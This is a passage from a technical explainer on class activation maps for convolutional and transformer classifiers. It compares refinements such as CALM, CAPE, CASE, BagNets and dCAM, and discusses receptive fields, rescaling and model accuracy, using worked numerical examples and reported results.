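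These arguments make it unlikely that a normally trained network has a map as misleading as the one in the example. But they rely on how people train networks, because a shift does not change the predictions. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not push a softmax classifier to relate such shifts to the content of an image. When weight decay has removed the shift completely, each class's map is its original map minus the average of all the class maps, so it still shows only what favours that class over the average class.

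### Sigmoid outputs

Networks that can assign several labels to one input usually replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each class:

*p<sub>c</sub>* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*S<sub>c</sub>*</sup>)

With a separate sigmoid output for each class, a class's probability depends only on its own score, so adding the same vector to every class's weights generally changes the probabilities. Apart from the bias, the class activation map divides the log-odds of having the label versus not having it, log(*p<sub>c</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*)), among the locations.

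Oh and Noh's remedy for softmax classifiers is to add a sigmoid branch that copies the design of the output stage but has new weights. They train this branch to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, keeping the rest of the network frozen. They then use the softmax branch to choose the class and the sigmoid branch to produce the map.

One test multiplied each image by its map and measured the average drop in confidence in the predicted class. A smaller drop suggests the map kept the important regions. For CAM on a ResNet-50, the average drop went from 44.2% to 13.9% on photographs of birds and from 48.9% to 3.8% on cars. For CAM on a VGG-16, it rose from 31.5% to 43.6% on cars. Across two networks, two datasets, five mapping methods and two measures, 5 of the 40 results got worse.

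Localisation improved less. With CAM on ImageNet, the share of images given the right class and a good bounding box rose from 47.7% to 49.4% for ResNet-50 and from 43.13% to 43.14% for VGG-16.

The sigmoid branch makes the map less faithful to the softmax prediction, and these tests do not measure that loss. The softmax prediction does not use the branch's weights, so the branch's map explains a second classifier that shares the same feature maps. Oh and Noh also set negative weights to zero before drawing the map, which removes all the evidence against the class, so the map no longer averages to the sigmoid branch's score.

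### Clipping and rescaling

Heatmap software needs values between 0 and 1. It commonly gets them either by setting negative cells to zero and dividing the rest by the largest value, or by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range. This scaling happens after the network has made its prediction. The table shows how it changes the original maps.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
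|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", clipped and divided by the largest | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Cat", clipped and divided by the largest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Cat", rescaled by its range | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The bottom left is empty in both channels, but rescaling the map for "cat" by its range gives that location a value of 0.5. Clipping negative values to zero gives the bottom left the same value as the top left, which counts strongly against "cat". Both methods give the strongest location in every map the same colour, so weak evidence can look strong.

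Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, object that nobody can say in plain words what such a value means. The best description they could find was the feature value at a location before the pooling and softmax, relative to the largest such value in the image. They also argue that CAM fails three requirements, or axioms, that other researchers had proposed for explanation methods:

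- Implementation invariance requires two models with identical outputs to have identical maps. Adding a constant to every class score leaves the probabilities alone but changes the clipped map.
- Sensitivity requires a location to have a non-zero value if and only if changing it affects the output. In the clipped map for "cat", the top left is zero, but setting its activations to zero raises the probability of "cat" from 27% to 62%.
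- Completeness requires the values to add up to the output. The clipped map for "cat" adds up to 2.

The last two failures depend on the processing and on the choice of output. Before clipping and rescaling, a class activation map meets both requirements for the class score, if we ignore the bias and treat each location of the last feature maps as an input, but it fails them for the probability. Implementation invariance is the most serious objection because it applies to the unprocessed map too. Kim and colleagues point out that rescaling by the range cancels a constant added at every location, but it doesn't cancel a shift in the weights, which adds different amounts at different locations. In the example, the rescaled map for "dog" would still change from 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.25 to 0, 1, 0 and 1.

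### CALM: a probability for each location

To meet all three requirements for the probability itself, Kim and colleagues changed the classifier. Their method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), assumes that the network recognises each image from a cue at one unknown location *z*. One branch of the network estimates where the cue is, *p*(*z*|*x*), where *x* is the image. Another estimates the class from each location, *p*(*c*|*x*, *z*), with a separate softmax at every location. The predicted probability is

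*p*(*c*|*x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*c*|*x*, *z*) *p*(*z*|*x*)

The map for class *c* consists of the terms of this sum. Each value is the probability that the cue was at that location and the class was *c*. The values add up to the prediction and are never negative, so the map needs no clipping.

The training data do not include the cue's location, so Kim and colleagues tried two training methods that do not need it. One maximises the probability of the correct label. The other, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the network's current estimate of the cue's location as a training target and updates that estimate as the network learns.

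"Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution" compares CAM and CALM maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts. For each pair, the test subtracts one species' map from the other's and checks whether the difference highlights those parts. The average precision was 34.3% for CALM with EM, 29.6% for CAM and 27.3% for CALM with the simpler training. By the paper's definition, each CAM map is rescaled before the subtraction, which may have put CAM at a disadvantage. In the dog and cat example, subtracting the clipped and rescaled maps gives 1, −0.75, 0 and −0.75. The locations on the right then look three-quarters as important as the top left, when the true figure is one-sixth.

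The change also affected classification accuracy.

| | Birds | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 70.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| CALM with EM | 71.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| CALM with simpler training | 59.6% | 70.9% | 70.6% |

CALM with EM was slightly more accurate on birds but 4.1 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to the simple final sum, which leaves more of the computation to earlier layers.

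CALM's maps tend to cover only the part of an object that distinguishes its class, so they can outline objects poorly. On birds, CALM with EM scored 52.5% for localisation, against 61.1% for CAM. CALM's maps are probabilities, so one can add them across classes. Adding the maps of all 200 bird species raised CALM's score to 65.4%, while adding CAM maps gave 63.4%.

### CAPE: regional values from an existing output layer

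In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) wanted regional probabilities without adding new branches. Applying the softmax at each location of an ordinary network and averaging the results gives different predictions from the network's own. In the dog and cat example, the local probabilities of "dog" are 99.8%, 27%, 50% and 27%, which average 51%, while the network predicts 73%.

CAPE makes a weighted average of local probabilities the network's actual prediction. If *M̄* is the average of all the class maps, with biases included in every map, the contribution of a location to class *c* is

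[*e*<sup>*M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*,*y*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>*M<sub>i</sub>*(*x*,*y*)</sup>] × [*e*<sup>*M̄*(*x*,*y*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*x*′,*y*′</sub> *e*<sup>*M̄*(*x*′,*y*′)</sup>]

The first factor is the local probability of the class, and the second is the weight of the location. The contributions from all locations add up to exactly the predicted probability. The only new parameter is a temperature, which controls how sharp the probabilities are.

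The new formula can change the prediction. With the original weights, it gives "dog" a probability of 44%, so the network would now predict "cat". With the shifted weights, it gives "dog" 27%. The shift changes the probability because it changes *M̄* and therefore the weights of the locations. A trained CAPE model's probabilities depend on the shift, so the shift is no longer arbitrary. But if someone applies CAPE to an existing network without further training, the result depends on whatever shift that network happens to have.

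Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train the CAPE layer to imitate the ordinary classifier's probabilities. The table gives results for adding the layer to a trained ResNet-50. The blood cell images come in two classes, normal and a type of leukaemia. "Overlap" is the area that the maps for the two most probable classes share, divided by the area that either covers.

| | Blood cells | Birds | ImageNet |
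|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary classifier | 90.5% | 83.3% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy, CAPE | 90.3% | 82.1% | 74.4% |
| Overlap, CAM | 0.1% | 75.9% | 84.4% |
| Overlap, CAPE | 4.9% | 13.4% | 11.0% |

With many classes, CAPE's maps for the top two classes are much more distinct than CAM's, but for blood cells, CAM's own maps barely overlap. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that classifiers with few classes tend to discard features that do not distinguish the classes. A simpler explanation is that weight decay can make each channel's weights sum to zero across classes. With two classes, one map would then be the negative of the other, and no location could remain in both after clipping.

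The same study reports 100% overlap for Grad-CAM on all three datasets. A ResNet-50 has the CAM architecture, so Grad-CAM on its last feature maps should have matched CAM. The discrepancy suggests a problem in how the study computed its Grad-CAM maps.

CAPE did worse than CAM in a test that multiplied the image by the map. The average drop in confidence on ImageNet was 17.5% for CAPE and 12.6% for CAM, probably because CAPE's maps remove the features that similar classes share. A variant called μ-CAPE restores those features and had a drop of 12.7%, but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

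CAPE's predictions are also much less confident than the ordinary classifier's. For one photograph of a German shepherd, the ordinary classifier gave the breed a probability of 73.9% and CAPE gave it 32.9%. The two sometimes choose different classes, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the ordinary classifier's decisions.

### CASE: how much maps for different classes overlap

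*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested whether maps from existing methods change with the class being explained. For correctly classified images, it compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes. A method passed if its typical overlap was significantly below 50%.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. With DenseNet-201, it passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer but failed when they came from the normalisation layer near the pooling. Fewer than 20 channels were typically active in the last convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer, so a map from the last convolution leaves out most of the evidence behind the class score.

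Maps for two classes can overlap heavily and still be faithful. A network may use the same head and fur to raise its scores for two breeds of terrier, and exact maps of the two scores should then both highlight those features. A method that drew random maps, however, would easily pass the test. The test measures whether a map can help a user see why the network chose one class over another.

Williamson and colleagues propose a contrastive map for that purpose. CASE finds the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target class and averages the gradients of their scores. If *γ* is the gradient for the target and *γ̄* is this average, CASE replaces *γ* with

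*γ* − (⟨*γ*, *γ̄*⟩/‖*γ̄*‖²) *γ̄*

where ⟨*γ*, *γ̄*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This removes the part of the gradient that points in the same direction as the average. CASE then multiplies the result by the activations, adds up the channels and clips negative values.

CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. To test faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet-50 it fell by 14.1 percentage points for CASE and 13.6 for Grad-CAM, and CASE and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly on any network. On VGG-19, the probability fell significantly further for two other methods (15.4 and 14.7 points) than for CASE (13.2).

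CASE does not remove the effect of a weight shift. In the dog and cat network, the original weights for the two classes are at right angles, so using "cat" as the contrast class leaves the map for "dog" at 4, 1, 0 and 1 (times 1/*N*). With the shifted weights, CASE gives 2.88, 1.08, 0 and 1.08, although the probabilities are the same. Subtracting the unprocessed map for "cat" from the one for "dog" gives 6, −1, 0 and −1 with either set of weights.

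## From feature-map locations back to the input

The algebra divides a class score among the locations of the last feature maps, but people read the class activation map as a picture laid over the input. Software makes that picture by stretching the grid, usually with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Zhou and colleagues call this step "simply upsampling" the map, and their derivation does not cover it. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Stretching the grid assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it, but a cell can depend on pixels much farther away.

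### Computing a receptive field

The receptive field of a location is the region of the input that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how to find its width by working backwards through the layers. If *r* neighbouring cells in a layer's output matter, the number that matter in its input is

*s* × *r* + (*k* − *s*)

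where *k* is the width of the filter and *s* is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step.

Take a small network with three convolutional layers and a pooling layer after each of the first two. Starting from one cell of the last feature map, the formula gives:

| Layer, from last to first | Width *k* | Stride *s* | Cells that matter in its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 |
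| Second pooling | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second convolution | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| First pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| First convolution | 3 | 1 | 18 |

The cell's receptive field is 18 pixels wide. The two pooling layers each halve the grid's width and height, so there is one cell for every 4-by-4 block of pixels. The stretched map therefore shows the cell over about 16 pixels, although 324 pixels (18 by 18) can influence it.

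Standard networks have many more layers. Araujo and colleagues give a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. These figures are for one software library's versions of the networks. Versions that shrink the feature map at different layers have somewhat different receptive fields.

The receptive field formulas also give each field's position. In ResNet-50, the top left cell's field runs from pixel −239 to pixel 243 in each direction, and the bottom right cell's field runs from −47 to 435. A standard input occupies pixels 0 to 223. All 49 receptive fields therefore contain the entire image, so the architecture alone does not rule out any pixel as the source of any cell's activation.

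### What padding adds

The negative positions come from padding. A filter centred on the edge of a grid extends beyond it, so most networks surround the grid with a border of extra values, usually zeros. Each layer adds a thin border, but in ResNet-50 they add up to the equivalent of 239 pixels on the left and at the top. The image fills 22% of the area of each receptive field.

Padding affects cells near the edge of the grid most, because it fills more of the central part of their receptive fields. Their activations can depend on how close they are to the edge as well as on what the image shows there.

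Padding also affects alignment. Araujo and colleagues show that if all filters have odd widths and equal padding on both sides, the first receptive field is centred on the first pixel. With one cell for every 32 pixels, the receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64, ..., 192. Bilinear stretching commonly places the cell centres at about 16, 48, 80, ..., 208, so a bright spot can appear about half a cell too far right and down.

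### The effective receptive field

A pixel at the edge of a feature-map cell's receptive field usually has much less influence on the cell than one at the centre. Luo, Li and colleagues explain this in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) by counting the paths from each pixel to the cell. With three layers of filters three pixels wide and a stride of 1, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and its pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the cell. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has seven times as much influence as either of the outermost ones.

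With more layers, this pattern approaches a Gaussian bell curve. Luo and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and found roughly the same shape in experiments with random weights and ReLUs. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field, to distinguish it from the theoretical one that the layer formula gives. In a stack of *n* similar layers, the theoretical width grows in proportion to *n*, but the effective width grows only in proportion to √*n*.

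Training can widen the effective receptive field. In a ResNet that labels the parts of street scenes, the field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, still far below the theoretical 505.

In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020), Kim, Koo and colleagues averaged the gradients of VGG-16's last feature map over many images and fitted a bell curve to the result. The curve's standard deviation was 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. On a 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. If the curve is right, only about 4% of the influence on a cell comes from those pixels, and half comes from within about 38 pixels of the cell's centre.

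They therefore replace bilinear stretching with a method that spreads each cell's value over the image as a bell curve of the measured width. To test it, they kept the half of each image with the highest map values and hid the rest. The network's confidence fell by 39.9% on average, compared with 47.9% for Grad-CAM. They had also replaced Grad-CAM's averaged gradients with the gradient at each location, as in HiResCAM, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the spreading. A curve averaged over many images also cannot show which pixels drove a cell in a particular image.

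### Finding the pixels behind one location

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) look directly for the pixels that drive a chosen location of the last feature map. They change the image in up to 500 small steps. Each step follows the gradient that brings the activations of all channels at that location closer to zero, and ignores every other location. They then slightly blur the difference between the altered image and the original, and take the pixels that changed most to be the ones that drive the location. They adapted the procedure from an earlier method for fooling networks.

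In a photograph of a bear, some feature-map locations in ResNet-101 traced back to a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear, while others traced back to wide areas of its body and the background.

Zhang and Günther also compared face-recognition networks of three depths on a face in profile. In the shallowest, IResNet34, each feature-map location depended mainly on a fixed local area. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, locations in the top row of the grid depended on the centre of the face instead of the area beneath them. They conclude that the assumption behind stretching class activation maps fails in deeper networks.

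For this part of their evidence, they print the results for every location in a few example images, but do not measure how far the pixels that drive a cell typically lie from it. Their procedure also finds the changes that most easily suppress a location, and a network can be sensitive to a pixel that contributed little to the original activation. The examples show that distant pixels can affect a cell in practice, but not how often a stretched map is misleading.

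A numerical test in the same paper gives some indirect support. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and Günther applied their procedure to the class score itself, which gives a map of pixels without stretching. They removed the highest-ranked pixels and scored how quickly the network's performance fell, with higher scores for a faster fall. With 10% of the pixels removed, their method scored 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.27. With half removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 against 2.17. Grad-CAM's stretched map was therefore worse at picking out the most influential pixels but not at finding the broader region. The test somewhat favours Zhang and Günther's method, because that method chooses pixels by how much changing them lowers the class score.

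### Why the maps still find objects

Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so if an object moves 32 pixels to the right, its activations in a 7 by 7 grid move one cell to the right, apart from effects at the edges. A channel could still respond in every cell to a face 100 pixels to the left of that cell, but such an offset is unlikely because pixels near the centre of the receptive field have the most influence. For this reason, Luo and colleagues suggest that deep layers may retain information about position.

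Localisation results are also consistent with map locations corresponding to input locations. In 1,401 ordinary photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the highest point of the map fell inside the box around an object 89.0% of the time for Grad-CAM and 91.4% for HiResCAM, both on a 7 by 7 grid. The objects were easy to hit because they covered 44% of the image on average, but maps unrelated to position would have missed far more often.

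These results support interpreting a bright cell as evidence from roughly that part of the image, but not interpreting the outline of a bright region or attributing a cell's value to a particular small detail beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that, strictly speaking, even ResNets do not guarantee that a cell's influence comes from the matching part of the image.

### BagNets: small receptive fields by design

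Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, object that it is unclear how CAM's heatmaps relate to pixels, because each cell draws on the whole image. They built networks, called BagNets, in which each cell draws on only a small patch. BagNets are ResNet-50s with many of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter with stride 1 does not enlarge the receptive field. The final receptive fields are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

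A BagNet ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so its class activation map is exact in the usual sense. Each value in the map also depends on only one small patch of the image. If the patches are 33 pixels wide, the pixels that affect a value are at most 16 pixels from the centre of its patch, horizontally and vertically. The map cannot show which pixels within the patch mattered.

BagNets are fairly accurate. The table compares them with two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt, showing how often the correct class was among each network's five highest-scoring classes on ImageNet.

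| Network | Correct class among five guesses |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 87.6% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP | 86.8% |
| VGGnet-GAP | 87.8% |

A BagNet that adds up evidence from 33×33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, was about as accurate as the best rebuilt networks of 2015. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for a ResNet-50, because they keep a finer feature-map grid.

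#### How local ordinary networks are

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They replaced square patches of an image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the patches are farther apart than the receptive field is wide, the changes in the class score from replacing each patch alone add up to the change from replacing them all. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

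In a network with the CAM architecture, the class score is an average over cells plus a constant, so two distant patches can interact only within a cell that depends on both. The stronger interactions in deep networks of this kind therefore show that their cells combine distant parts of the image. This evidence on Zhang and Günther's claim about depth is more systematic than the example images and agrees with them.

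Even so, BagNet maps were good at finding the patches that mattered to other networks. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 highest-ranked patches of 8 by 8 pixels and measured the probability that remained for the leading class. When the 33-pixel BagNet's map ranked the patches, ResNet-50's probability fell to 0.29. The best of four methods that computed the map from ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38. Much of the evidence that deep networks use is therefore local, even if their feature-map cells can combine it over long distances.

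### The limit set by the grid

Even if each cell depended only on its own patch of the input, a map could not show detail smaller than a cell. Zhou and colleagues call the size of the grid the "mapping resolution". They removed the later layers of GoogLeNet to raise this resolution from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, which improved localisation despite the loss in classification accuracy described earlier. Removing layers also narrows the receptive fields, so the improvement may not come from the finer grid alone.

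Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a way to tell when a grid is too coarse. A target that covers a fraction *ρ* of the image occupies about

*n* = *ρN*

cells, where *N* is the number of locations. After bilinear stretching, the highest point of the map is at the centre of a cell. A small target can lie between the centres, and then no choice of weights can put the highest point inside it. They estimate that a target should span at least two cells in each direction, or four cells in total. This is a cautious rule of thumb. A target one cell wide and one cell high already contains the centre of some cell, but one twice as wide and high contains a whole cell however it lies on the grid.

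In a 7 by 7 grid, a 2 by 2 block of cells covers 8% of the image, or 64 by 64 pixels of a standard 224 by 224 input. In a 14 by 14 grid, a block of the same number of cells covers 2%.

They tested the rule by combining the map from a 7 by 7 layer with one from an earlier 28 by 28 layer. Two of their measures, the share of the highlight inside the object's box and the overlap with that box, improved for small objects but got worse over the full set of photographs. The shift from better to worse came at an average object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. On a third measure, whether the map's highest point fell inside the box, adding the finer layer helped at every size. The gain fell from 21 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image to 1 point for those covering more than 35%.

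Pituitary tumours in brain scans fell below the limit, covering 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell on an 8 by 8 grid. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, compared with 5.7% for HiResCAM. With the method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, adding a 30 by 30 layer raised this share from 7.3% to 27.7%.

A map can still miss a target that covers enough cells. Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, occupied 2.5 and 3.0 cells, but HiResCAM's highest point was inside the tumour in 12% of the glioma scans and 56% of the meningioma scans. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, in which case a faithful map would highlight tissue outside the tumour.

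Maps made from earlier, finer layers can show more detail, but they are not guaranteed to add up to the score because non-linear layers lie between those feature maps and the pooling.

### Time series that keep their length

The time series networks of Wang and colleagues keep the series at its original length, so their maps don't need stretching. The four-cell limit matters much less for these networks, because even an event lasting four time steps occupies four cells.

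The receptive field still spreads evidence over neighbouring time steps. With a stride of 1 throughout, each layer widens it by the filter width minus one. Three layers with filters of 8, 5 and 3 time steps give a receptive field of 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 steps, so a spike lasting a single step can change 14 consecutive values of the map. Three such sets of layers give a receptive field of 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 steps. These are short distances in a series of several hundred steps, so a map from such a network is usually much more precise than one stretched over a photograph. However, it locates evidence only in time and doesn't show which of several parallel measurements the evidence came from.

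### Transformers

In a standard vision transformer, each patch can draw on every other patch from the first attention layer onwards, so every token's theoretical receptive field is the whole image. How much each patch draws from the others depends on the image, so the contributions don't follow a fixed bell curve centred on the token's own position. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* concludes that one cannot expect CAM to work on transformers, because nothing guarantees that a token mainly reflects its own part of the image.

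Tokens can still correspond to their original image locations after attention, partly because each layer adds its result to the token's existing values instead of replacing them. Karjauv's small transformer with a linear output layer ranked the correct class first at nearly as large a share of the object's locations as the convolutional ResNet-18 did. But this correspondence depends on what the network learns, so good maps from one transformer are only weak evidence that another's will be good.

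For any of these networks, a user can check a map by covering the pixels beneath its brightest cell and computing the map again. If the cell's value barely changes, much of the evidence for it probably came from other pixels. The cover should blend in with its surroundings. Zhang and Günther point out that a black square adds sharp edges, which the network may treat as features of a class.

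## What happens to the map when the model is inaccurate

The class activation map of an inaccurate model is still exact, because the derivation holds for any weights, even random ones. Boniol and colleagues require the model to be accurate enough. The map is faithful to the model even without this, but accuracy matters when someone uses the map to learn what distinguishes the class in the data.

An engineer can use the map to investigate why a classifier keeps confusing washing machines with tumble dryers, however inaccurate the classifier is. But using the map to find when a dishwasher was running requires a model that has learned what a dishwasher's electricity use looks like. Otherwise, the dishwasher score is meaningless, even though the map still shows exactly which time steps raised it.

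### Maps that follow general activity

Suppose a network has useful feature maps but random output weights, drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation *τ*. For a given image, the map value at each location is then a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation

*τ* √(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)<sup>2</sup>)

The largest values, positive or negative, tend to occur where the channels are most active overall. Their signs are arbitrary, because reversing every weight gives an equally likely set of weights and turns the highest location on the map into the lowest. Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so two locations where the same channels are active usually get the same sign. The map for any class then roughly follows the general activity in the image or its negative.

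The total activation at each location, summed over all channels without class weights, can be a good guide to where objects are. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, computed these totals for a ResNet-50 and drew a box around the locations with above-average values. They tested a network trained on ImageNet and untrained networks with random weights, and compared the results with CAM. The table shows how often the box overlapped sufficiently with the true one.

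| | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained | Birds, trained | Birds, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all channels | 51.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| CAM | 52.9% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 26.0% |

The sum of all channels found objects almost as well in an untrained network as in a trained one. The test is fairly easy because many of these photographs have one prominent object, but the plain sum still did much better than CAM on the untrained network. Cao and Wu attribute CAM's drop to its reliance on trained output weights. The arbitrary signs of untrained weights may explain much of the drop, since they would invert about half of all random maps.

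Cao and Wu suggest that layers of convolution and ReLU are more likely to set backgrounds to zero than objects because backgrounds tend to have less texture. Depth seems to help, since untrained networks with fewer layers scored as low as 39.7% on ImageNet and a deeper one scored 50.0%. Replacing ReLU with arctan, which does not set negative values to zero, lowered the score to 36.6%.

On ImageNet, CAM with a trained network was only one percentage point better than the trained sum, which contains no information about the class. A map that covers the object is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the class. CAM's advantage was larger for birds, at about five points.

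### Weak evidence in strong colours

Rescaling the map can hide the difference between a model with strong evidence and one with almost none. For example, two networks that choose between "dog" and "cat" might both give "cat" a score of 0 on this photograph.

| Map for "dog" | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 85% |
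| Network B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0175 | 50.4% |
| Either map, rescaled by its range | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | | |

Rescaling subtracts 1 from each value and divides by 2 for network A, and subtracts 0.01 and divides by 0.02 for network B. The resulting heatmaps are identical, but setting the top left to zero lowers the probability of "dog" by 12 percentage points in network A and by about 0.2 points in network B. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that rescaled maps are not comparable across classes, and the same applies to maps from different models. Drawing both maps on one fixed scale, in units of the class score, would show the difference.

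However, the size of the values does not prove that a model is accurate or inaccurate. If all the output weights and biases of network B were 100 times as large, the model would be far more confident but choose the same class for every photograph, so its accuracy would not change. A network can also memorise its training examples, give them high scores and still do no better than chance on new ones.

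### dCAM: which variable mattered?

Boniol and colleagues tested the accuracy condition while working on time series with many variables, such as readings from the 76 sensors of a surgical robot. In an ordinary convolutional network for such data, each filter in the first layer covers all the variables and adds up the results. The feature maps then show when a signal occurred but not which variable it came from, so the class activation map cannot show which sensor mattered.

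Sliding the filters along each variable separately gives a map with one row per variable. But such a network never combines information from different variables before the final pooling, so it cannot learn a class defined by, for example, two sensors spiking at the same moment.

The dCAM network instead receives the variables in several orders. With three variables A, B and C, its input has the rows ABC, BCA and CAB. Each filter covers a whole row, so the network can compare variables, and the map has a row for each order. A high value in row BCA shows that this order raised the class score at that time, but not yet whether A, B or C was responsible.

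To find out, Boniol and colleagues use the fact that a filter has a separate weight for each position in the row. If a variable matters, moving it to another position should change the map. If it does not, moving it should change little. They shuffle the variables many times, 100 in the main tests, and run each shuffled series through the trained network without retraining it. For every variable *d*, position *p* and time *t*, they then average the map values of the rows that have that variable in that position. If *M̄<sub>d,p</sub>*(*t*) is this average, the final map is

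dCAM<sub>*d*</sub>(*t*) = Var<sub>*p*</sub>[*M̄<sub>d,p</sub>*(*t*)] × *μ*(*t*)

where Var<sub>*p*</sub> is the variance across positions and *μ*(*t*) is proportional to the average over all variables and positions. The average picks out the times that mattered, and the variance picks out the variables.

dCAM is not exact in the way CAM is. The map of each shuffled series divides that series' score exactly, but dCAM then multiplies a variance by an average, and the product is not a share of any score. An untrained network would also have some variance, because its random filters treat positions differently. The support for dCAM is therefore experimental.

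#### Orders that the network classifies correctly

Shuffling a series can change the input so much that the network no longer classifies it correctly. Boniol and colleagues write *n<sub>g</sub>* for the number of orders, out of *k*, that the network classifies correctly. The final map averages over all *k* orders, so if *n<sub>g</sub>*/*k* is low, most of that average comes from inputs that the network assigned to another class.

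They suggest using *n<sub>g</sub>*/*k* to estimate the map's quality, because in real data nobody knows which time steps and variables truly mark the class. Computing this ratio still requires the true class of the series. Without it, a user can only count how many orders lead to the same prediction, which measures consistency rather than correctness.

#### Classification accuracy and map accuracy

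The experiments used artificial series with two equally common classes and between 10 and 100 variables. In the easier task, one class contained planted patterns in two of the variables and the other did not. In the harder task, both classes contained planted patterns and differed only in whether the patterns occurred at the same time.

Boniol and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well a map ranked the planted time steps and variables above the rest. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores from about 0.02 with 10 variables down to 0.002 with 100. The table shows results on the harder task for their version of a ResNet, with patterns from two collections of series.

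| Variables | Accuracy, StarLightCurves | Map score | Accuracy, ShapesAll | Map score | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 58% | 0.05 | 72% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 59% | 0.003 | 61% | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.004 | 58% | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The maps were usually much worse when the network classified poorly. Across all the artificial datasets, map score and classification accuracy followed a roughly logarithmic curve for each of three architectures. A ResNet with filters that slide along each variable separately showed the same pattern. With 10 variables from StarLightCurves, it had 100% accuracy and a map score of 0.92 on the easier task. On the harder task, which it could not learn, it had 53% accuracy and a map score of 0.025, close to a random map's score.

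The share of correctly classified orders rose linearly with the network's accuracy between 70% and 100%. Below 70% accuracy, the share varied widely, so an inaccurate network could still classify most orders correctly. Maps were usually poor when the share was low, but they could also be poor when it was high.

Boniol and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate model "cannot be used to identify discriminant features", but their table includes exceptions. With 60 variables from ShapesAll, the ResNet was right only 61% of the time, yet its map score of 0.34 was more than 100 times a random map's score. The accuracy is an average over ten training runs, which could include both good and bad networks. For example, two perfect runs and eight at chance level would average 60%.

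Accurate models could also produce poor maps. Among the dCAM networks with an average accuracy of 100%, map scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. An ordinary ResNet also reached 100% accuracy on the easier 10-variable ShapesAll task, but its class activation map scored 0.09 because the map had the same values for every variable.

Adding variables makes classification harder, but it also gives the map more places to be wrong and requires more shuffles for a stable average. The tests used 100 shuffles regardless of the number of variables, so some of the decline in map quality may not be due to lower accuracy. Comparing networks of different accuracy on the same dataset would better isolate the effect of accuracy.

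### Maps before and after training

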